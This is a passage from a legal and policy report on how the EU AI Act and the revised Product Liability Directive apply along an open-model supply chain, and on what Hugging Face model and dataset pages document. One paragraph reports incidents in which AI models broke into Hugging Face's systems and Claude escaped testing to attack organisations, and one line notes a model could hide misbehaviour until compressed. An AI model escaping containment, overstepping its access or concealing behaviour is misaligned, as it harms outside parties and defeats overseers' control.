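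Enforcement depends on whether the authorities have enough staff. The European Commission acknowledged in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that member states still had to make sure their authorities were properly designated and resourced. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

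### Who can complain

D can complain to the European Commission if it believes A has broken the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission asks complainants to explain why they qualify as downstream providers and to give enough information to assess the breach. Under Article 89, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a complaint must also include a point of contact for the model's provider. D therefore has to trace C's file back to A before it can complain.

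D cannot complain anonymously, although the Commission treats complaints as confidential. A company that rents access to a model may hesitate to report a supplier that could cut it off. D has less to fear because it has its own copy of the model under a licence that A cannot revoke. If D's complaint leads to formal proceedings and the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, the Commission must let D express its views before closing the proceedings.

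B cannot use this channel because it publishes a model, not a system. E and the applicants cannot use it either. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is open to any person or organisation, but only for complaints about systems that the AI Office supervises, so an applicant with a complaint about D's tool should go to the national authority. Complaining that B or C left their changes undocumented would not help, because the Act probably does not require either of them to document anything.

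### Cases so far

The first known inquiries into particular companies concern security incidents. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic reported that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) treats these requests as the first test of the new powers.

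On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

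The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act exempts research and the incidents happened during tests. In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The AI Office sent model providers requests for information in August, but no publicly known case concerns a developer's failure to give documentation to a downstream company like D. It is therefore still unclear how the Commission will interpret the duty to inform downstream providers, or how seriously it will treat a breach.

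### When the new liability rules start

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law that did not make clear whether software was a product. The new directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and the old law continues to apply to earlier products.

EU countries must write the Directive into national law by the same date. If a country is late, an injured person there cannot rely on the Directive alone against a company, because directives do not impose duties directly on private parties. The country's courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as possible, but the wording of that law may not allow them to treat software as a product. Claimants should therefore check whether their country has passed its new law.

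The start date also creates a problem for products built on older models. If A released its model in March 2026 and D sells a product containing it in 2027, the new rules apply to D. A could argue that the old law still applies to its model, because A placed the model on the market before the start date. The claimant could reply that the relevant date is when the finished product was placed on the market. The Directive does not explicitly settle this question, and the answer could affect claims over many open models already in use.

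### Whom an injured person can sue

Suppose all the parties release their files in 2027, and D sells consumers a smart heater instead of a CV tool. C's file turns the owner's typed instructions into commands for the heater. The owner asks for a lower temperature, but the model sets the maximum. The heater starts a fire that burns the owner and destroys some furniture. At first, nobody knows whether A's training, B's fine-tuning or C's compression caused the mistake.

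The owner must prove that the heater was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

| Party | Can the owner sue it? | Can D recover money from it? |
|---|---|---|
| D, heater maker | Yes | – |
| A, developer | Possibly, if its release was commercial | Possibly |
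| B, fine-tuner | Possibly, if its release was commercial | Possibly |
| C, volunteer | No | Not under the Directive |
| Hosting site | Probably not | Probably not |
| Shop that sold the heater | Only if it fails to identify a responsible company | Not applicable |

D is the safest party for the owner to claim against. As the manufacturer, D is liable for the whole heater, including any defective component it chose to build in. It cannot exclude this liability in its terms of sale, or reduce it by showing that somebody else contributed to the accident.

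**Volunteers and open-source developers.** The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. According to its recitals, a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in the software, and the software's author is not. D is therefore liable for defects caused by C's mistakes. Even if a court decides that a file of weights is not open-source software, C is not liable, because C has not placed anything on the market commercially.

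A is in a weaker position. Under the Directive's recitals, uploading open-source software to an open repository counts as making it available on the market only if this happens in the course of a commercial activity. A is a provider under the AI Act only because it made its model available in the course of a commercial activity, and the Directive uses almost the same words. It would be awkward for A to accept that its release was commercial under one law and deny it under the other. A university might avoid both laws, but a company that publishes a free model to attract customers for its paid services probably could not.

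A could also argue that its weights are only information, which the recitals exclude along with "the mere source code of software". This argument is weak once D has built the weights into a heater, because the Directive's definition of a component includes intangible items.

A has a better defence if the fault lies in the heater's design, because the maker of a component is not liable for a defect attributable to the design of the finished product. All language models make mistakes, so A could argue that a safe heater needs a separate temperature limit that no model can override. A would also escape liability by showing that its original file probably did not have the defect and that B or C introduced it later.

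**Companies that modify a product.** Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside its manufacturer's control, and then makes it available commercially, is liable as a manufacturer. The test has no compute threshold. If product safety rules do not define a substantial modification for the product, the change must meet two conditions:

- it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee;
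- it creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

B's fine-tuning could meet both conditions even though it used far less than a third of A's compute. B might therefore have no documentation duties under the AI Act but still be liable for a fire. Hacker and Holweg's proposal to judge modifiers partly by the consequences of their changes would make the two laws more alike. B can avoid liability by proving that its change did not affect the defective part, but this is hard to prove for a language model because fine-tuning can alter behaviour unrelated to its purpose.

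**Companies outside the EU.** If D were an American company, the owner could sue the importer or D's authorised representative in the EU. If D had neither, the owner could sue the company that stored and shipped the heater.

The same rules apply to the makers of components. If A were Canadian, its EU representative under the AI Act might be liable for the model, since the Directive's definition of a representative covers anyone with a written mandate to carry out specified tasks for a manufacturer. Firms that act as representatives may not expect to pay for fire damage. If A were an open-source developer exempt from appointing a representative, the owner would have one fewer party to sue.

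**Shops and platforms.** A shop is liable only if the product's owner cannot identify a responsible company in the EU and the shop does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month. The same applies to an online marketplace where consumers buy from traders, but only if it presents the product so that an average consumer would think the marketplace or someone under its control is supplying it.

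The site that hosted C's file probably does neither, because D downloaded the file for free and is not a consumer. A cloud company that ran the model for D would face a greater risk of liability. Its service could count as a component if the heater needed it to perform one of its functions, and the company could then be liable for defects in the service.

### How missing documents affect the owner's claim

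The owner may not need any documents. A court must presume that a product was defective if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, and a heater that raises the temperature when the owner tries to lower it seems to qualify. If the damage is typical of such a defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused it. D can try to rebut both presumptions.

Suppose instead that the heater caught fire overnight and nobody remembers what the owner had typed. If the owner's claim is plausible, the court can order D to disclose the relevant evidence it has, with protection for trade secrets. D may also have to compile new documents from its existing records. But D cannot disclose B's training data, because D never received it. The Directive has no rules on disclosure by third parties, so the owner might have to sue A and B as well to see their records.

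The effect of a missing document depends on why it is missing:

| Why the document is missing | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| D has it but disobeys an order to disclose it | The court presumes a defect |
| Safety law required D to keep a log, and D did not | The court presumes a defect, if the rule was meant to prevent this kind of damage |
| A did not publish its training summary | Probably none, because the summary is not a safety requirement |
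| B kept no record of its fine-tuning, and no law required one | No presumption from this alone |

In the last case, another rule lets the owner show only that a defect or its cause is likely, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works or why its design makes the case difficult.

Missing records can therefore hurt D more than the owner, because D needs evidence to disprove a presumption. D can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, but courts judge that defence by the most advanced knowledge available, so D cannot rely on not having known how C compressed the model. Countries may also restrict the defence. It fails if a simple comparison of B's and C's files would have revealed the error.

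D also remains responsible after the sale for as long as it can update the heater's software. If D replaced C's file with a newer one that caused a fire, or failed to supply an update that the heater needed to stay safe, it could not defend itself by arguing that the heater was safe when it left the factory. This gives D another reason to keep checking A's page for newly discovered faults.

### Who pays in the end

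If several companies are liable, the owner can claim the full amount from any one of them. A company that pays can then try to recover money from the others under national law.

D would first have to test A's, B's and C's versions with the same instruction to find out which one introduced the fault. If only C's version failed, D would probably bear the whole loss, because C is not liable under the Directive. If B's version also failed but A's did not, D could try to recover money from B.

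This comparison requires the exact versions that went into C's file. An injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to sue generally ends ten years after the manufacturer placed the product on the market, or 25 years for injuries that develop slowly. B could delete its model page long before then, so D should keep its own copies of all three files and their descriptions.

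Contracts can also prevent D from recovering anything. A company that builds software into its product may agree not to seek money from the software's maker if the maker had fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in annual turnover or assets when it released the software. If A was that small, it could argue that the disclaimer in its Apache licence is such an agreement. D could reply that a general disclaimer in a standard licence is not a clear waiver of this particular right. Either way, the owner can still sue A, because no contract can limit liability towards an injured person.

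### Discrimination and other harms outside the Directive

The Directive would do little for an applicant whom D's CV tool ranked too low because of a foreign name. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised damage to mental health), damage to property the victim does not use exclusively for work, and loss of data the victim does not use for work. Under the recitals, discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely financial losses do not by themselves lead to liability. A lost salary is a purely financial loss unless it results from an injury, so most rejected applicants would have no claim against A, B or D under the Directive.

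Applicants can still use equality law, usually against E as the employer. If an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, EU law requires the employer to prove there was none. An applicant who sees only a rejection letter may struggle to establish those facts. Article 86 of the AI Act should help somewhat once the high-risk rules apply, because it entitles people to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in certain significant decisions about them. E would have to provide the explanation, but it may know little more about the model than the applicant.

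In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It covered claims that require proof of fault, and the Commission gave discrimination by AI in recruitment as an example. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so applicants must rely on their own country's rules of evidence. If E pays compensation, it could try to recover the money from D under their contract, but D would struggle to pass the cost on to B or C, with whom it has no contract beyond a licence.

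## What model pages document today

D needs to know what A, B and C did to the model to test its tool, complain to a regulator or recover money after an accident. The pages they wrote on the hosting site may be its only source. On Hugging Face, each model can have a model card, which combines free text with machine-readable labels for things like the licence and the parent model. The uploader writes both and may leave out either. Well-kept cards usually describe a model's architecture and test scores, but few cards explain where the training data came from. Many of these omissions are probably lawful.

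### Mentions of the AI Act

*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) looked for every explicit reference to the Act on Hugging Face. It covered the site's public models, datasets and Spaces (hosted applications) up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. The study searched about 4.2 million cards, 1 million discussions, and the titles and messages of 73 million commits (recorded changes to files) for "AI Act", "AIA", "Artificial Intelligence Act" and the regulation's number.

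The search produced 3,332 matches. Two coders independently gave each match one label from a short list and agreed on 96% of them. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.93 out of 1. They settled their disagreements together and discarded more than half of the matches as irrelevant or not in English. The search term "AIA", for example, also matches the code for Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands.

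| What the record contains | Cards | Discussions | Commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim of compliance, or a statement of who is responsible | 1,128 | 16 | 63 |
| Material for understanding the Act | 137 | 7 | 34 |
| A tool for checking compliance | about 117 | 3 | 35 |
| A claim that the Act does not apply | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| A report of an alleged violation | 3 | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 1,394 | 41 | 132 |

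Of the cards, 0.033% mention the Act. Of the 1,012 model cards that do, 955 mainly claim compliance or assign responsibility, typically in a sentence or a short paragraph. One owner wrote that a system "may qualify as a high-risk AI system". Others told users in the EU that compliance was their responsibility.

Such statements are of little use to D, because D cannot learn from a general assurance which data A used or how A tested for bias. A sentence that makes users responsible does not free A from its own duties.

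Some of the nine claims that the Act does not apply rest on mistakes. One owner argued that a model was not general-purpose because the Act's threshold "targets models trained with more than 10^23 FLOPs". That figure is the Commission's rough test, not a threshold in the Act. Even if the model was not general-purpose, a company could still build it into a high-risk system. Another owner labelled a repository "uncertified" because no authority could yet certify it, but the Act has no certificate for models.

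The discussions are limited evidence that users check each other's compliance. Users alleged a violation in 15 of the 41, but one user opened ten of those. The repositories' owners hid two of that user's posts, and other people reported the user for spam in three cases. Four of the other five complaints concerned licences or copyright, and one concerned ethics.

The owners of the image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 announced in the discussions that they had deprecated both models, partly to get ahead of the Act's requirements. A company like D that had built a product on either model would have had to replace the model or keep using it without support.

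### What the search could not measure

The 0.033% figure does not measure compliance with the Act. A developer can name the Act on a model's card without complying with it, and can publish a training summary or copyright policy without naming the Act on the card. The developer keeps the technical file for the AI Office and can send other information privately to companies that build on the model. The search also missed repositories that users can open only after accepting the owner's terms, and cards in other languages.

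Most of the cards may also belong to models that the Act's documentation duties do not cover. Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation*, collected data on 760,460 models in July 2024. Among the most common names were "ppo-LunarLander-v2", a popular exercise in which a program learns to land a simulated spacecraft, with 5,660 models, and "test", with 3,900. None of the studies described here counts the general-purpose models that companies have released since August 2025, and that count is needed to work out how many developers are breaking the rules.

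Mojica-Hanke and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits but conclude that compliance documentation on the site is insufficient, and they call for automated checks. Their evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that people who publish models rarely explain on the card how the Act applies to them. Researchers have to read the cards for substance to find out what they do contain.

### What the cards describe

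About two thirds of models have a card. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), a workshop paper covering 1.86 million models, reports a share of 67%, and the share was still 66% in September 2026. An earlier study of 32,111 model cards (Liang and colleagues, 2024) found that fewer than half of models had one. These figures count any card, however short. In the 2025 data, half of the cards had fewer than about 240 words, and the shortest had 11 characters.

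*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face and recorded whether each card covered each of 11 topics in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. More than 90% of the cards addressed the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% addressed safety evaluation, and about 60% addressed bias and fairness, often superficially. Roughly 60% named uses for which the model was unsuitable. Only about 20% discussed interpretability, meaning how people can understand why the model produces a particular output.

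These rates are probably too high for the site as a whole, because Mamirov and colleagues describe their 100 cards as diverse but not as a random sample, and a third of all models have no card. The differences between topics are more informative than the rates themselves. D can usually find out how a model is built and how it scores on standard tests, but a card that mentions bias in one sentence will not help D predict how the model treats foreign names.

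Information that is on a model card may still be hard for software to find because section titles vary. The 100 cards used 947 different section titles, including 97 for information about how to use the model and 52 for evaluation.

Mamirov and colleagues also scored 50 models using all the public documentation they could find. Three language models voted on whether each item was present. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. A low score does not by itself show a breach of the Act, because the researchers chose their own items and weights and started partly from Annex IV, which sets out the technical file for high-risk systems. In the example chain, D has to write that file, not A.

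### What dataset pages reveal

If B fine-tunes A's model on a public dataset, the dataset's page usually won't explain where the text came from. Kapitsaki (2026), in *Regulatory compliance-readiness in the AI Supply Chain*, used automated techniques to analyse 11,682 Hugging Face dataset cards, all for openly accessible datasets with at least 500 downloads, and checked a sample by hand. According to a summary by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, only 3.47% of the cards described the source data, and 6.81% had a section on bias and limitations. Some datasets also had fields for personal or other sensitive information, which was the main focus of Kapitsaki's study.

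*The Operationalization Gap* (Sivizaca Conde, Rößler-von Saß et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in 29,000 dataset descriptions from Hugging Face and Zenodo, a repository for research data. The study checked for a responsible person or organisation, a statement of origin and information for tracing the data. Individual items appeared occasionally, but descriptions with all three were "exceptionally rare". Datasets used to train models had better descriptions than others, but few of those were complete either.

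A dataset's popularity seems to matter more to how well it is documented than its use in training. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) examined 7,433 dataset cards from March 2023 and found that 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets had cards with every section Hugging Face suggested filled in, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. Completing a section is a low standard, however, and Kapitsaki's results suggest many datasets with hundreds of downloads still lack the most useful details.

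Under the AI Act, someone who only publishes a dataset generally has no duty to document it, so these gaps are mostly lawful. They still make it harder for others to comply. If A trained on a poorly described dataset, it could name the dataset in its training summary but might not be able to explain what was in it.

Most model cards do not name any datasets. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues collected the labels of 1.92 million models in August 2025 and found that 7.1% named a dataset (*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, 2026). Stalnaker and colleagues had found 9.9% a year earlier. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), a study of licences, warns that research based on these labels covers only the popular and disclosed part of the supply chain.

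Disclosure is more common among the models people download most, but it has fallen sharply. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) combined Hugging Face's internal download records with paid annotators' research on the most popular models. Models whose developers disclosed available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. Most of that decline came before the duty to publish training summaries began in August 2025, so it shows what developers did when disclosure was voluntary.

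### Licences

Only 37.8% of models and 27.6% of datasets in Stalnaker and colleagues' data had a machine-readable licence label. To check whether unlabelled models had a licence elsewhere, one of the researchers read the cards of the 100 most downloaded ones. Just 16 did, usually on a linked GitHub page.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that many publishers don't mention the Act because they rely on the open-source exemption. If so, many of them may be mistaken, because a developer who grants no licence cannot qualify. About 22% of the models in Stalnaker and colleagues' data were labelled Apache 2.0 or MIT. Both licences probably pass the Commission's test, and some less common ones would too. But many of the unlicensed models are exercises and narrow tools, whose owners need no exemption.

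A licence label alone may not be enough to rely on. Apache 2.0, MIT and similar licences require anyone who redistributes a work to include the licence text and keep the copyright notices. Jewitt and colleagues checked 4,077 models labelled with such licences and found that 95.8% lacked the full text. Only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications on GitHub that used the models.

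Jewitt and colleagues call this "permissive washing" and warn that people who reuse such models may fall outside the licence. That risk may be modest when the owner has clearly chosen a standard licence, since anyone can look up the text. Missing notices are a more practical problem, because D cannot pass on a notice that A never wrote. Companies like D also tend to lose the notices they do receive. Only 5.75% of applications built on models with complete licence documents kept the model's notice.

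### What changes from parent to child

Models on Hugging Face are often built from models that belong to someone else. Stalnaker and colleagues traced more than 53,000 chains from an original model to its last descendant. The most common length was three models, and the longest chain had 40. In over 80% of the chains, the owner of the last model owned none of the others.

Parties like C also matter more than they used to. Longpre and colleagues describe a new layer of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune or repackage other developers' models. One of these intermediaries, the account lmstudio-community, received 16.4% of all downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, more than any original developer.

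Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card was on average about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of the derived models' cards contained wording such as "automatically generated". This wording appeared on the cards of fine-tuned models but not on those of compressed or merged ones, probably because common fine-tuning software generates a card automatically. Such a card may list B's training settings accurately, but it cannot include B's reasons for choosing its data unless B adds them.

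Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 parent-child pairs and found that the child also had a different licence in 15% of them, with changes tending to go from restrictive to permissive. Stalnaker and colleagues found differences in 24% of 274,104 pairs, but they also counted pairs where only one model had a licence. Complete replacements made up 13% of their pairs, which is close to Laufer and colleagues' figure.

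The most common licence replacement in Stalnaker and colleagues' data was from a non-commercial Creative Commons licence to Apache 2.0, with 11,001 cases. Another 7,427 cases replaced Apache 2.0 with a non-commercial Creative Commons licence, which Apache 2.0 generally allows. But B cannot remove A's ban on commercial use by relabelling the model. If D relied on B's label, it might sell a product that A's licence forbids it to sell.

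The wrong label could also leave D without A's documentation. A's non-commercial licence would rule out the open-source exemption, but if D saw only "Apache 2.0" on B's and C's pages, it might assume that A was exempt and never ask for it.

### Missing and wrong parents

The share of models that name a parent rose from 15.4% in July 2024 to 29.6% in August 2025. The rest include original models, which have no parent, and many models that clearly have one but don't name it. Among 187 of the most popular models, Stalnaker and colleagues found eight compressed versions, and none named the original in the proper field. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out in *modelDNA* that the field is optional and nobody verifies it.

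When owners do name a parent, the reference can be unusable. Stalnaker and colleagues could not trace 2,501 of the declared parents, and owners listed 675 models as their own parents. In 16,477 cases, the owner gave a model's name without its publisher. "roberta-base" probably means a well-known model from Facebook, but 39 other models had the same name. References can also go out of date when somebody renames a model or an account.

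Sometimes a card's text names the parent model even when the parent label is missing. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) describes a simple program that collects the model names in a card's text without using the parent label. The correct parent was among those names in 54.3% of 2,055 test cases. All of these models had a known parent, so the program would probably do worse on the site's less documented models.

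When a model page names a parent model that researchers can trace, the label seems to be mostly correct. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) tested 101 of these labels by comparing the models' weights. Its method describes each layer of a model by how it relates tokens to one another, so it can compare models of different sizes. Two labels conflicted with the weights, and a few more models were closer to a different model than to their declared parent. The sample is small, and owners who name a parent may be more careful than average.

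In one case, a research dataset listed an Nvidia model as a descendant of one Qwen model, but the Nvidia model's card named a different parent. The weights showed no relationship to the parent listed in the dataset, and Ritch concluded that the dataset was probably wrong, not the card.

This kind of test could let D confirm that C's file came from the same family as A's model, even if C's page were blank, because compressing a model to 4 bits moved it only 0.26 from the original in Ritch's experiments. Ritch estimates that comparing 1,000 models of that size would cost about $30 in computing, not counting download time. Bin Adil and Aamir used another method based on weights and identified the right parent for all 13 derived models in their test. They could also estimate how much each source had contributed to a merged model. Neither method can show what data B used, and Ritch's cannot show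 which of two related models came first.

### Which gaps may be lawful

The table compares what the studies found with what EU law requires developers to publish. Most of the data come from before August 2025, when the new duties began to apply.

| Information | How often model pages contain it | Must anyone publish it under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Over 90% of a small sample of cards | Yes, developers using the open-source exemption |
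| Licence | 38% of models have a label | Developers need an open licence for the exemption |
| Limitations | Often mentioned, rarely in depth | Yes, developers using the exemption, but with no set level of detail |
| Training data | 7% of models name a dataset | Yes, all providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary |
| Results of bias tests | About 60% of a small sample mention bias, often superficially | No |
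| Energy use | Rarely | No, it belongs in the technical file |
| Parent model | 30% of models name one | Usually not |

A developer that does not use the exemption can send the architecture, licence and other required details directly to companies like D, so a public page that omits these details is little evidence that the developer failed to provide them. If A relied on the exemption but did not publish the architecture or limitations on its page or elsewhere, the model might not be exempt.

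A missing training summary is the hardest gap to excuse, because even developers exempt from other documentation duties must publish one. Google, Meta and OpenAI have each published at least one since Blankvoort and colleagues found none from them in January 2026. A missing summary can still be lawful if the model is not general-purpose or is old enough that its developer has until August 2027 to comply.

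In the example chain, D would probably find A's architecture, licence and general test scores. It might also find a training summary, but probably not a test of how the model treats foreign names. B's page would be shorter, perhaps with text generated by its training software, and C's might not name B. B and C could leave out their data, methods and parent models without breaking the AI Act, because neither is likely to be a provider.

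## What record a marketplace would need for each model

No EU law requires a hosting site to keep records about the models it stores, and B and C can legally leave most of their work undocumented. The site could still ask for the missing facts in its terms of use. It would need a separate record for each version of a model, because A's documents may describe a different version from the one D is using.

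### The record field by field

In the table, "provider" means a party with a provider's duties for a general-purpose model, such as A. "Uploader" means anyone who publishes a file, including B and C.

| Fact | Rule that calls for it | Who supplies it | Who may see it | Can the site check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | Training-summary template, for providers; Digital Services Act, for traders selling to consumers | Uploader | Public for businesses, only the site for volunteers | Yes, for registered companies |
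| EU representative | Article 54, for providers outside the EU without the open-source exemption | Provider | Public | Yes, by asking the representative |
| Version and file hash | None, though the Code of Practice's form has room for both | Uploader (version), site (hash) | Public | Hash yes, version name no |
| Parent models and their versions | Usually none | Uploader | Public | Partly, by comparing weights |
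| Method and compute of the training or change | Annex XI, for providers | Uploader | AI Office, or the public if the uploader agrees | Method partly, compute no |
| Data used in a change | Article 53(1)(d), for providers; California's AB 2013, for many fine-tuners too | Uploader | Public, in summary | No |
| Licence | Annexes XI and XII; Article 53(2), for the exemption | Uploader | Public | Yes, including conflicts with the parent's licence |
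| Training summary | Article 53(1)(d) | Provider | Public | Existence yes, accuracy no |
| Copyright policy | Article 53(1)(c) | Provider | Provider decides | Only if the provider publishes it |
| Tested capabilities and known failures | Article 53(1)(b), or 53(2) for exempt models | Uploader | Public for exempt models, otherwise companies like D | Partly, by repeating tests |
| Excluded uses and territories | Annexes XI and XII, for use policies; none for territories | Uploader | Public | Only for conflicts with the licence |
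| Output marking | California's AI Transparency Act, for images, video and audio | Uploader | Public | Yes, by generating samples |
| Incident contact | None for most models | Uploader | Public, or through the site | Yes, by sending a test message |

EU law does not generally require anyone to publish a model's file hash, the name of its parent model or an incident contact, yet D may need these most. Without the hash, D cannot tell which version a document describes. It also needs the parent's name to find A's documents, and a contact to ask about faults. Most of the other rules apply only to providers, so nearly every entry for B and C would be voluntary. The main exceptions are in California, which probably requires B to summarise its data and would require both B and C to mark the output of an image, video or audio model.

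The site can establish some facts itself. It can compute the hash, log the upload date, read the number of parameters and the compression format from the file, and test whether an image generator marks its output. It can also check that a training summary exists and that every section contains text. But it cannot tell from the weights which text B trained on, how much compute A used or whether A follows its copyright policy. It can only ask the uploader to declare those facts.

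### Labels and bills of materials

On Hugging Face, the obvious place for the record is the block of machine-readable labels at the top of the model card. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* page explains that uploaders can name one or more parent models there. According to the site's *Hub documentation*, uploaders can also specify whether the new model is a fine-tuned version, a merge, a compressed copy or an adapter (a small add-on file of trained weights), or let the site infer it.

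A label shows only what the uploader declared. The parent label identifies a page rather than a version, so if A's file is replaced, B's label leads to a model that B was not built from. Adding the parent's hash to the label would identify the right version. Hugging Face's *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* (2024) suggested model cards as a way to prepare for compliance, but according to Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation*, they are optional.

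A software bill of materials lists a product's components in a format that other software can read. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI models and datasets. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) announced that the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies had agreed in May 2026 on what a bill of materials for AI should contain. Those elements add to the ones for ordinary software, which a wider group of agencies updated in July in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

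The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) recommends recording each model's producer, version, hash, licence, training methods, known limitations and predecessor, among other things. It also recommends recording each dataset's origin, how it was collected and whether it is sensitive. This list would fill about half of the marketplace's record, but it has no separate fields for an EU representative, training compute, a copyright policy, excluded territories or output marking.

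Two of its conventions would be useful to a marketplace. It distinguishes the author of the bill from the producer of the model, so the site could write a bill for C's file without appearing to have made the file. It also tells authors to enter "unknown" for some missing facts, such as a version or a hash, instead of leaving the field blank. D could then see that somebody had looked for the fact and not found it.

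The G7 list is voluntary, though Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that it could help companies comply with parts of the AI Act. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of digital products to draw up a bill of materials, but not to publish it. BSI (2024), Germany's cybersecurity agency, explained shortly before the law was adopted that manufacturers would keep the bill for their own use and give it to the authorities on request. If the law covers D's tool, D will have to list the tool's components, but the law will not give D a right to see the facts that A, B and C hold.

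*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) tested how much of such a bill today's model pages could fill. It used a tool from the security organisation OWASP to generate CycloneDX bills for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The average bill scored 54 out of 100 for completeness. This overstates completeness, because 20 of the points are for basic fields, such as the bill's own serial number, that every bill contained. Only 73% of the bills contained a licence, 39% a dataset and 17% any technical limitations. Nearly all had a description, but all except 211 of these were placeholder text.

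Some of these results probably reflect the tool more than the pages. None of the 97,940 bills contained an intended use or an evaluation metric, although many model cards include them. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the way the tool extracts information may have affected which fields appeared. Because they generated all the bills themselves, their study does not show how many publishers supplied a bill in 2026.

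A bill generated from C's page cannot contain anything that C left out, but D's software could read the bill automatically and alert D when an entry changed.

### Signatures and repeatable compression

To sign a model, A computes a hash of each file and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. Anyone with A's public key can then confirm that the files came from the holder of the secret key and have not changed since. Nvidia signs the models in its own catalogue this way, in the OpenSSF Model Signing format. Checking the signatures on download was still a manual step in mid-2026, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026).

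A signature does not show that A's documentation is accurate or that its model is safe. It also stops being useful once somebody changes the file. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that each round of fine-tuning or compression needs new hashes and a new signature. C could sign its compressed file, but D would learn only that the file came from whoever holds C's key. C could have tampered with the model before signing it.

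D could check C's work by repeating it. If D compressed B's version with the same software and settings and got a file with the same hash, it would know that C had changed nothing else. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined whether publishers of compressed models record enough for this. They took the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, and excluded two that contained no weights. None of the remaining 198 recorded enough to repeat the compression exactly. The original weights and other input data were available for up to 148, but none fully recorded how the publisher had built the compression software, and only 19 named its release.

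Publishers would need to disclose only a little more for others to reproduce their compressed files. For four well-documented repositories, Liu and Tsai could reproduce only one of eight compressed files from what the publisher had disclosed. When they added how many bits each part of the model received and a compiler setting that affects rounding, they reproduced seven of the eight exactly on a common type of processor.

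Some compression methods also use a calibration file, which records how strongly each weight affects the model's output on a sample text. Liu and Tsai recomputed one of these files from the publisher's sample text and got slightly different numbers, which changed 141 of the 335 blocks of weights in the compressed model. C would therefore have to upload its calibration file and name the sample text.

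Repeating the compression would not reveal a model that someone had prepared to behave normally at full precision and misbehave once compressed. C's work would pass the check because C had compressed the model honestly, so D would still have to test the compressed file.

### What a child model can inherit

If B names A's model as the parent of its own, the site could fill in part of B's record from A's. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) compared about 151,000 pairs of parent and child models on Hugging Face. The children kept, on average, 98.2% of the parent's configuration keys (the names of its technical settings) and 88.4% of the tags on its page. Facts about a model's architecture therefore usually still apply after someone modifies it. The percentages do not show that the parent's test results still hold for the child.

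A cautious site would pass on warnings automatically, but not assurances. If A reports that its model ranks foreign names too low, B's and C's records should show this until somebody tests their versions. A's report that its model passed a bias test should not be copied to those records, because B's fine-tuning or C's compression may have changed the result.

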